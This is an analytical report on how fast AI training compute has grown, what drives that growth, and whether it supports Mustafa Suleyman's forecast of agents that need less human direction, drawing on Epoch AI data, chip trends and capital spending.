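# Exponential growth in computing power and the future of generative AI

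## The argument from growing compute to AI that needs less direction

Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of text, images and other data, then produces new material of the same kind, such as essays, pictures or computer programs. Training this software takes an enormous amount of computation. According to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the computation used to train the most advanced language models grows about fivefold a year. Some technology leaders conclude from this growth that AI systems will soon carry out long projects with little human supervision.

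Growing compute may well lead to AI that needs less direction, but the growth alone does not show that it will. The conclusion also depends on claims about algorithms, what models can do and how people choose to use them, and each claim needs its own evidence.

### The vocabulary of compute

Researchers measure computing work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. "Compute" means the amount of calculation that someone uses or has available. Training compute is the total FLOP used to make a model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses to answer a question or work on a task.

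In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps before they answer, which uses more inference compute. The report finds that since January 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra compute at the time of use. A count of training FLOP therefore leaves out part of the cause of recent progress.

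Training compute grows exponentially, multiplying by a roughly constant factor in each period. If the largest training run this year uses one unit of compute and that amount grows fivefold a year, the largest run will use 5 units next year and 3,125 in five years. If the amount instead grew by 4 units a year, it would also reach 5 next year, but only 21 in five years. Small errors in the growth rate compound too. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth since 2020 is 4 to 6 times a year, which over five years compounds to between about 1,000 and 7,800 times.

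The same growth rate can be expressed as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity growing at a constant percentage rate takes to double, or in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. Growth of five times a year means a doubling time of 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year.

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* plots the largest estimated training run since 2010 on a logarithmic scale, which gives every factor of ten the same height, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. On an ordinary chart, the latest values would flatten all the earlier ones against the axis. But the logarithmic scale makes it harder to see how much larger the recent increases are. The step from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP looks the same height as the step from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, though it adds a hundred billion times as much computation.

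### Suleyman's essay

The clearest statement of the argument is Mustafa Suleyman's essay *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (8 April 2026). Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI (Landymore, 2026). He puts training compute at 10¹⁴ FLOP for early deep learning models and at more than 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest models of 2025. That is a trillionfold rise, or about forty doublings, though the ratio depends on which early model is used as the starting point. In his view, everything else in AI follows from this growth.

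Suleyman explains the growth in computing power by comparing it to a room full of people with calculators, where each press of the equals key is one FLOP. The workers can get faster, as Nvidia's leading chip did when it went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 2,250 trillion in 2024. They can also wait less for numbers, which engineers achieve by stacking memory next to the processor and using shorter, less precise numbers. And far more of them can work on one calculation, because fast networks let hundreds of thousands of chips operate as a single machine. Without those networks, the largest training runs would be impractical. One of the 2024 chips, at its full rated speed, would need about 1,400 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 would need about five days at that speed, and longer in practice because chips are idle part of the time.

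Training times show the combined effect. In 2020, eight Nvidia chips took 167 minutes to train a language model called BERT. In early tests, eight recent chips took 3.4 minutes. Suleyman adds the gains from software, citing research that found the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months.

Suleyman then forecasts another thousandfold increase in effective compute by the end of 2028. He believes this will drive a move from chatbots to "near human-level agents". An agent is a model that uses tools and takes many steps toward a goal. He describes the agents he expects as semi-autonomous, and imagines teams of them writing code for projects that last days, weeks or months, negotiating contracts and managing logistics. He accepts that energy is a constraint, since a single rack of 72 chips draws as much power as roughly 100 homes, but answers that solar power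 and batteries have become far cheaper.

Suleyman documents chips, memory, networks and training times in detail, but he offers no measurements for agents. He cites no test of how long a task an agent can finish today, and he doesn't estimate how much a thousandfold increase in compute would lengthen it. He also has a commercial interest, since Microsoft markets AI assistants under the name Copilot, and he praises the company's own Maia 200 chip in the essay. That interest does not make his figures false, but it is a reason to look hardest at the claims he gives no figures for.

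Suleyman has since sounded more reserved about jobs. In June, *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that he expected AI to automate mundane tasks in the next 18 months, but not to take over white-collar jobs. Okemwa presented this as a retreat from an earlier claim. It does not contradict the April essay, because the 18 months end a year before the date of the thousandfold forecast.

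*The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (Suleyman, 2026), the shorter version of the argument published in *MIT Technology Review*, contains a confusing slip. It says that "training data" has grown a trillion times, but the figures it gives, from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ flops, count calculations rather than words, images or other examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5 times a year, from billions of data points to trillions, which is closer to a thousandfold increase than a trillionfold one. Suleyman's full essay correctly refers to training compute.

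In his passage on memory, Suleyman uses "effective compute" to mean the number of calculations a computer actually performs during a training job, as opposed to its theoretical peak. This report uses a broader, more useful meaning, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a chosen reference date. If a developer uses five times as many FLOP as last year, and better methods halve the FLOP needed for a given result, effective compute has risen tenfold. The thousandfold forecast probably refers to effective compute in this broader sense, since the magazine version arrives at it after describing gains in algorithms as well as the growth of computing capacity.

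### Five links

Written out step by step, the reasoning is a chain:

1. The physical compute that developers use for training grows.
2. Better algorithms and data make each unit of it go further.
3. The resulting effective compute makes models more capable.
4. More capable models let agents finish longer tasks.
5. Agents that finish longer tasks need less human direction.

Growth in physical compute, measured by chips, power and the length of training runs, is the best documented part of the chain, but the rate depends on what is counted. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, well below the fivefold annual growth in the compute used for frontier training runs. The figures for individual models are also estimates, and Poleg warns that they are least certain where developers have not released the details.

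To show that algorithms and data make compute go further, researchers have to compare how much compute the same score requires from one year to the next. Suleyman says the compute required halves every eight months, which amounts to a gain of about 2.8 times a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2 to 6 times a year from a 2024 study. That range is wide for forecasting, because over three years it compounds to a gain of anywhere from 8 to 216 times. Some experts also expect AI systems to speed up AI research itself, in which case more capable AI would add to these efficiency gains.

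Growth in effective compute does not by itself show that models become more capable, just as a company can double its research spending without doubling its discoveries. To test whether compute raises capability, researchers need to compare models trained with different amounts of it, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They use the results to fit scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data or training compute. They must then show that lower error brings an ability somebody cares about.

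AI capabilities may also follow a different growth pattern from computing power, which grows exponentially. Since reasoning models appeared, the best models have improved linearly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, gaining 14 points a year. Progress could still be fast, since a few points might separate a model of little practical use from one that can do a competent colleague's work, but researchers have to establish separately how much practical difference a point makes.

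The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) addressed the same uncertainty in its scenarios for 2030, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reproduces. They range from a halt in progress to a marked acceleration, and the OECD considers all of them plausible. It compares a halt to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. It compares steady progress to Moore's law, under which the computing power of chips doubled about every two years for five decades. The evidence behind the scenarios stops in December 2025, but the two comparisons still show that smooth growth can either continue or level off. Telling which will happen requires knowing what drives the growth.

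A model that answers hard questions well may still fail at a task that takes hundreds of actions, so agents have to be tested on whole tasks to see whether greater capability lets them complete longer ones. The evaluation group METR therefore measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a task takes humans when the agent is predicted to succeed at it with a given probability, usually 50%.

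The final link in the essay's argument has the weakest support. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent that can only operate a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day in the background without supervision. On this view, an agent that can finish longer tasks allows people to direct it less, but whether they do depends on the product, how serious a mistake would be and who is responsible for it. Benchmarks can't settle that question. The evidence has to come from real work, and it has to cover who made which decisions, how often people stepped in, and what they had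 to repair afterwards.

### What "less human direction" can mean

Human direction is the work people do to set an AI system's goals, divide its tasks, correct it as it works and check its results. A system can need less direction in at least four senses, which forecasters often conflate.

In the plainest sense, an AI agent needs less direction when it works longer before it stops or somebody interrupts it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds. The rise was smooth across the release of new models, which suggests that users' growing trust and ambition contributed alongside capability. Running time is also a poor measure of ability, because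 a better model may finish the same job sooner.

METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic points out that this figure describes how difficult the task is, not how long the model runs. An agent might do a five-hour job in twenty minutes. Suleyman's phrase "months long projects" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean projects that an agent works on for months, or projects that would take people months and an agent a week.

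People may also check less. New users of Claude Code let it act without asking for permission in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Instead of approving each action in advance, they step in when something goes wrong. Counting only approvals would therefore overstate how much control people have given up.

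In the most far-reaching sense, needing less direction means that the AI chooses the goals. In the roughly 400,000 Claude Code sessions behind Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, and what counts as done) but only about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, which commands to run). A similar division appears in *MatHarness* (2026), which describes an agent for long research projects in computational materials science. People make technical corrections once and store them as reusable instructions, but in every project they specify the objective, steer at critical forks and decide when to stop. *MatHarness* argues that only these recurring interventions show how independent the agent is. That is fair if later projects run into the same technical problems, but it overstates the agent's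 independence if they keep producing new ones.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang turn such differences into a scale based on the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Researchers have not settled on a vocabulary, though. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, also lists a scale on which the AI is the consultant and a person calls on it when needed, a nearly opposite division of control from one in which the user is the consultant.

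Two of the OECD scenarios differ in how much direction AI systems need, which is the distinction that matters most for Suleyman's forecast. If progress continues at its recent pace, AI systems in 2030 carry out many professional tasks that would take a person a month, while people still supply the high-level directions. If progress accelerates, the systems work towards broad strategic goals and can revise those goals when circumstances change. Suleyman's semi-autonomous agents fit the slower scenario, since an agent could write code for weeks unsupervised and still be working on a project that a person chose.

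## How training compute has grown

Few developers publish how many FLOP a training run took, so researchers estimate the number. If they know enough about the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the length of the run in seconds, and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Utilisation stays well below 100% because chips spend part of the time waiting for data or for each other. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) assumes 40%.

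Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour's work by one Nvidia H100 chip) and cost $490 million. An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second, so at 40% utilisation those hours would yield only 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 5 × 10²⁶, the chips would have had to run at 57% of that peak, or do some of the work in a faster, less precise number format. Epoch AI inferred the number of H100-hours from details of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up from it.

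Researchers can also estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Training compute is therefore about 6 × parameters × tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's list of large models.

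When developers of closed models don't disclose these details, Epoch AI estimates training compute from indirect evidence. Anthropic's comments suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI could conclude only that the run used between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, a ninefold range. When there is no information about cost either, Epoch AI uses benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate the closed model's compute from its score. In a test on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. Epoch AI does not use this method for reasoning models, which raise their scores by using extra compute when they answer, so its list has no figure for OpenAI's o1 or o3. Estimates made this way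 also can't be used as evidence that more compute raises scores, because the method assumes that relationship.

Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4.5, a closed model that OpenAI released in February 2025, show how widely such estimates can vary. Its list puts the model's training compute at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and marks the number as low-precision. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustrative cost for the model's pretraining, and elsewhere estimates that the true cost was slightly below Grok 4's. At Grok 4's rate of about 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, these costs would buy between 2 × 10²⁶ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or three to eight times the listed figure.

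### Fivefold growth and its sources

Epoch AI finds that training compute among the five largest models at any time has risen about 10,000 times since 2020, the basis for its figure of fivefold annual growth. Because compute has grown so much, an error in the estimate for a single model has a limited effect on the trend. If the estimate for the latest model were wrong by a factor of three, a growth rate calculated from the first and last models alone would be about 4.1 or 6.1 times a year instead of 5. A line fitted through many models would change less. Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, at 3.5 times a year.

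The growth came from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. Epoch AI measured each of these among the ten largest models at a time, starting in 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× |
| Product of the three | 3.65× | |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× |

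The product is lower than the direct estimate because developers disclose different facts about different models, so each row draws on a different set of models. When Epoch AI used only the models with all three numbers, the product grew 4.27 times a year and the gap disappeared. Rising utilisation may have contributed a factor of around 1.1 a year, but only 22 models had figures for it.

On a logarithmic scale, used because the factors multiply, more chips account for about two-fifths of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for just over a quarter. Among the five largest models, more chips account for nearly half. The split depends somewhat on the starting date, since counting from 2017 raises the growth in chip speed to 1.6 times a year. Longer runs cannot keep adding to growth indefinitely. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make poor economic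 sense.

Pilz and colleagues reached a similar answer using data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5 times a year, as the number of chips and the speed per chip each grew 1.6 times a year. In 2019 the leader was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 chips. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips and over 50 times the performance, so each of its chips was seven or eight times as fast as Summit's.

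The performance of company-owned systems grew faster than that of the rest, by about 3 times a year when Pilz and colleagues measured each system in its fastest number format. Training runs also became 1.4 times longer each year. Multiplying the two rates gives growth in training compute of about 4.2 times a year, which matches what other researchers found for 2018 to 2024. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but this matters less here than it would in an estimate of the total because the data include about half the systems behind the 25 largest training runs.

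### What made the chips more useful

Engineers originally designed the graphics processing unit (GPU) to draw video game graphics, which requires doing the same simple calculation for many points on the screen at once. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. Each entry in the result can be calculated separately, so a GPU can divide the work among thousands of small processors. A conventional processor is better suited to long sequences of steps that each depend on the last. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic. Each of the first Tensor Cores could multiply two four-by-four matrices and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, doing 64 multiplications and 64 additions.

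Chips also gained speed by using less precise numbers. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, but training tolerates coarse numbers well. Halving the number of bits halves the memory each number needs and usually doubles a chip's speed. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found that built-in support for 16-bit arithmetic in 2016, followed by Tensor Cores, raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold.

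Gains from lower precision will run out because few halvings remain below 4 bits. They can also make progress look faster than it was. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular measure of GPU progress named after Nvidia's chief executive, for mixing 16-bit and 4-bit speeds. This gives a growth rate nearly double their own. Counts of training FLOP have a related weakness, since 8-bit and 32-bit operations each count as one.

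A chip can calculate only as fast as data arrive from memory. High-bandwidth memory stacks memory chips beside the processor, so data travel a short distance along thousands of connections. The first Nvidia datacentre chips to use it, in 2016, could move up to 732 gigabytes a second, more than twice the best rate of the previous generation. But memory bandwidth has still grown more slowly than calculation speed. Across 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit calculation speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory bandwidth every 3.4 years. The speeds are theoretical peaks, and the widening gap makes peak calculation speed harder to reach in any job that moves a lot of data.

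Suleyman's figures show the same gap. Between 2020 and 2024, the speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose about sevenfold and its memory bandwidth fourfold. That rise in bandwidth is equivalent to doubling every two years, which would also be exponential growth, though slower, but Suleyman calls it "not quite exponential".

The links between chips matter because the largest models do not fit on one chip, and chips sharing a training run must repeatedly combine their results before continuing. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a rack at a combined 130 terabytes a second. InfiniBand, a type of network that connects racks, went from 200 gigabits a second in 2018 to 800 in 2025. Adding chips still brings less than a proportional gain. In one of Suleyman's examples, eight H100s trained BERT in 5.5 minutes and 256 did it in under 20 seconds, which is about 16.5 times the speed with 32 times as many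 chips. BERT is tiny by current standards, so communication probably takes up more of the time than it would in a large run.

### Moore's law and the growth in spending

Moore's law strictly concerns the number of transistors on a chip, which doubles every two years, or grows 41% a year. The 16-bit speed of Nvidia's datacentre GPUs has grown faster, at 62% a year. Suleyman notes that the time eight chips took to train BERT fell thirtyfold between 2020 and 2023, when Moore's law would predict only a threefold gain. But those are the dates of the tests. Nvidia introduced the older chip design in 2017 and the newer one in 2022, and over five years Moore's law predicts a nearly sixfold gain. The thirtyfold gain is still far larger, though some of it probably came from better software.

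Buyers have paid for much of the extra speed. The launch price of each year's fastest Nvidia chip rose by 22.7% a year between 2007 and 2025, and its power rating rose from 171 watts to 1,100. Across all the datacentre GPUs, 16-bit performance per dollar grew by about 41% a year, almost exactly the pace of Moore's law.

Epoch AI measures how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips buys each quarter, and finds that it has grown 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Because the period is so short, the next generation of chips could change the estimated growth rate considerably.

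These gains are too small to explain fivefold annual growth in compute. If compute rises 5 times a year and training costs rise 3.5 times, compute per dollar rises by a factor of 1.43 a year, close to both measures of chip performance per dollar. At these rates, by the time compute has grown 10,000-fold, spending has grown about 1,300-fold and compute per dollar about 8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 78% of the growth. An older estimate cited by Pilz and colleagues puts the rise in training costs at only 2.4 times a year, which would lower that share to 61% if compute grew 4.2 times a year. On either estimate, most of the growth came from developers spending more, and it can continue at this pace only while they keep multiplying their budgets.

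### The trillionfold claim

Suleyman's trillionfold rise implies faster growth than any of these measurements. Going from 10¹⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 15 years requires compute to grow by a factor of 10^(12/15), or about 6.3, each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, which compounds to a factor of about 4.5 billion over 15 years. Suleyman's total for the same period is more than 200 times larger.

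The difference comes from what each figure compares. Epoch AI's rate describes the trend across many models, while Suleyman's is the ratio of one model to another, and in 2010 the models varied enormously in size. An image-recognition network from the University of Montreal used 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP that year. A language model from Johns Hopkins University used 5.4 × 10¹⁶, about 150 times as much. The implied growth rate depends heavily on which of them comes first:

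| First model, 2010 | Last model, 2025 | Total rise | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suleyman's 10¹⁴ FLOP | Suleyman's 10²⁶ FLOP | 1 trillion | 6.3× |
| Montreal, 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.4 trillion | 6.5× |
| Johns Hopkins, 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ | 9.3 billion | 4.6× |
| Johns Hopkins, 5.4 × 10¹⁶ | Suleyman's 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.9 billion | 4.1× |

Suleyman compares a small model from 2010 with the largest from 2025. This fairly conveys how far the field has come, but it overstates how fast the largest training runs have grown. The choice of last model matters less, because a fivefold difference in its compute changes the growth rate by only about half a point.

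Forecasts depend heavily on the assumed growth rate. Three more years of growth at 6.3 times a year would multiply compute by 250, while three years at 4.4 times a year would multiply it by 85. Epoch AI recommends a baseline of 4 to 5 times a year because it found recent growth in that range among notable models in general, the largest models, the top language models, and the top models of leading companies.

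### GPT-5 and later models

OpenAI used to increase training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Epoch AI attributes this to a change in where extra compute helped most. Before reasoning models appeared around September 2024, most developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, which is all later training, including reinforcement learning. The techniques behind reasoning models made post-training much more productive. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, a developer could now get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining, for example by spending $20 million on it instead of $200 million, with $2 million spent on post-training in both cases.

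OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, data and time, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. GPT-4.5 had also disappointed. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, says in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

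The fivefold trend describes growth in the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top ten for training compute when they were released, so a very capable model that used less compute can fall outside the group. This is why GPT-5 did not interrupt the trend. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its compute, while Grok 4 used about 24 times as much. The compute used to train the most capable models can therefore grow much more slowly than the trend for years at a time.

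Training compute also leaves out the experiments that come before the final run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A final run as expensive as Grok 4's would be about 5% of the 2025 figure. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included. If a developer uses a large model to write synthetic training data for a smaller one, it is also unclear whether some of the large model's compute should count toward the smaller one's total.

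Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5, and it appears to have been right. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, it said the model came from its largest-ever training run, on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The total compute in FLOP also depends on the length of the run and the utilisation of the chips. But 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, at 40% utilisation, would pass the total for Grok 4, the largest known run, in about 64 days, so Astra may well have overtaken it. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports plans to bring 400,000 GPUs online for what comes next.

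## How long compute can keep growing this fast

Training compute can keep growing fivefold a year only if developers keep getting more chips, and chip sales are growing more slowly. This hasn't yet held back the largest runs, because a few companies have been taking a growing share of the world's chips. Four growth rates are easy to confuse here:

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
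| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | Since 2020 |
| Compute that OpenAI uses | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| World's installed stock of AI compute | About 3× | 2025 |
| Compute of the chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* adds up different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of an Nvidia H100. A Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

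Quarterly sales grew about sixfold in 2023, when demand surged for Nvidia's new H100, and have grown more slowly since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The installed stock is growing faster than sales because it is still catching up with the earlier surge. If sales keep growing 2.5 times a year, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and 2.6 times in 2027, and its growth will then approach 2.5 times a year.

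### The leading companies' share

The most detailed analysis of who uses these chips is Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026). Its best evidence comes from OpenAI, which disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power grew faster than its electrical power because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose 17-fold over those two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.74 million, while its electrical power rose less than tenfold.

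Anthropic had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) 615,000. Some of these estimates are rough. DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know exactly how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

The world total is also uncertain, because new chips take time to install. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. With a three-month delay, OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% of operating compute, and all five labs had 38%. With a six-month delay, those shares were 24% and 51%. Epoch AI gives a range of 15–20% for OpenAI and Anthropic together. Much of the rest runs smaller developers'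 models, cloud customers' work, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world total grows by taking a larger share of it, but not for long. In Epoch AI's example, they start with a 20% share, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's triples. Their share after *t* years is 20% × (4/3)^*t*, which is 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five. It would pass 100% during the sixth year, so one of the two growth rates has to change before then. If the world's stock grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year, in line with recent sales, their share would double in 18 months and reach 100% in under three and a half years.

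They also have to outbid other users, many of whom hold long contracts. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 site (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Hourly GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Newer figures suggest that the two companies are now growing at different rates. In November, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. Spending is an imperfect guide to compute, because a dollar buys more compute as chips improve and less as rents rise. Anthropic is probably still gaining share, but it is harder to tell whether OpenAI is.

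A developer's largest training run can grow faster than its total compute because the run uses only a small share of that compute. Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which all of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could have supplied in less than six days. A developer could make its largest run many times larger without buying hardware if it took chips away from experiments and customers, though it might have to link chips at several sites. So the fivefold growth in training runs could continue for several years after fourfold growth in the leading companies' total compute ends.

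### Capital spending

Once the leading companies have no more compute to take from others, their compute can grow only as fast as total production. For it to keep quadrupling every year, the world's chip output would have to quadruple too. A dollar buys about 30–49% more chip performance each year, depending on the period measured, so spending would need to rise 2.7 to 3.1 times a year. Epoch AI considers $1 trillion of spending plausible for 2027. At that growth rate, spending would reach $19 trillion to $29 trillion in 2030, roughly a sixth to a quarter of current world GDP. Epoch AI concludes that spending could grow like this only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth.

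Even maintaining the current growth in chip sales is expensive. Chip performance per dollar improves 49% a year, so the total computing power sold can grow 2.5-fold a year only if buyers spend about 70% more each year. Capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew that fast between 2023 and early 2026, according to Epoch AI, while their operating cash flow grew only 23% a year.

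In the first nine months of 2026, the five companies spent $556.9 billion on capital projects and generated $542.9 billion from operations, the first such shortfall in data going back to 2011 (Murugaboopathy, 2026, *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*). Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back shares, and Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter. Meta's share price fell in October despite earnings that looked strong at first glance, according to Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*.

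Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in data centres, computing hardware and networking at 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its share before the boom.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft still plan to spend more. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined 2026 plans at between $720 billion and $740 billion. Wall Street forecasts that they could spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (The Daily Upside, 2026). But $1 trillion would be an increase of only about 40%. Combined with a 49% improvement in chips, that would slow the growth in annual compute sales from 2.5-fold to about twofold.

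Those who expect growth to continue point out that the big technology companies are still profitable and can borrow. The shortfall so far is $14 billion, which is small compared with their spending. If cash flow grew by 29% again and spending grew by 40%, the gap would reach about $80 billion in the first nine months of 2027. If spending grew by 70% instead, the gap would be about $250 billion. An $80 billion gap looks manageable for companies of this size, but a $250 billion gap would require heavy borrowing every year. The credit-rating agency Moody's has already warned that current plans could threaten the companies' credit quality.

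AI developers can also get others to pay for the hardware up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind computing capacity for Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was below $9 billion when it announced the programme. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a company created to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments service the debt, and if it defaults, Broadcom, which supplies the chips, covers most of the losses on $30 billion of it. Google gives similar support for another $15.2 billion, which went into five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

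That is convincing for the next year or two, especially as Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026. But investors lent only $4.5 billion of the chip money without Broadcom's backing, and charged 8.5% interest on it, against 5.75% on most of the rest. So lenders trust Broadcom and Google at least as much as Anthropic. Google's parent, Alphabet, is among the companies now spending more than their operations bring in.

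### Memory and chip production

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows that the main shortage has moved from packaging to memory. Packaging was the scarcest component in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its packaging lines. By the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were consuming nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory, which comes from three companies: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Memory's share of the cost of chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025.

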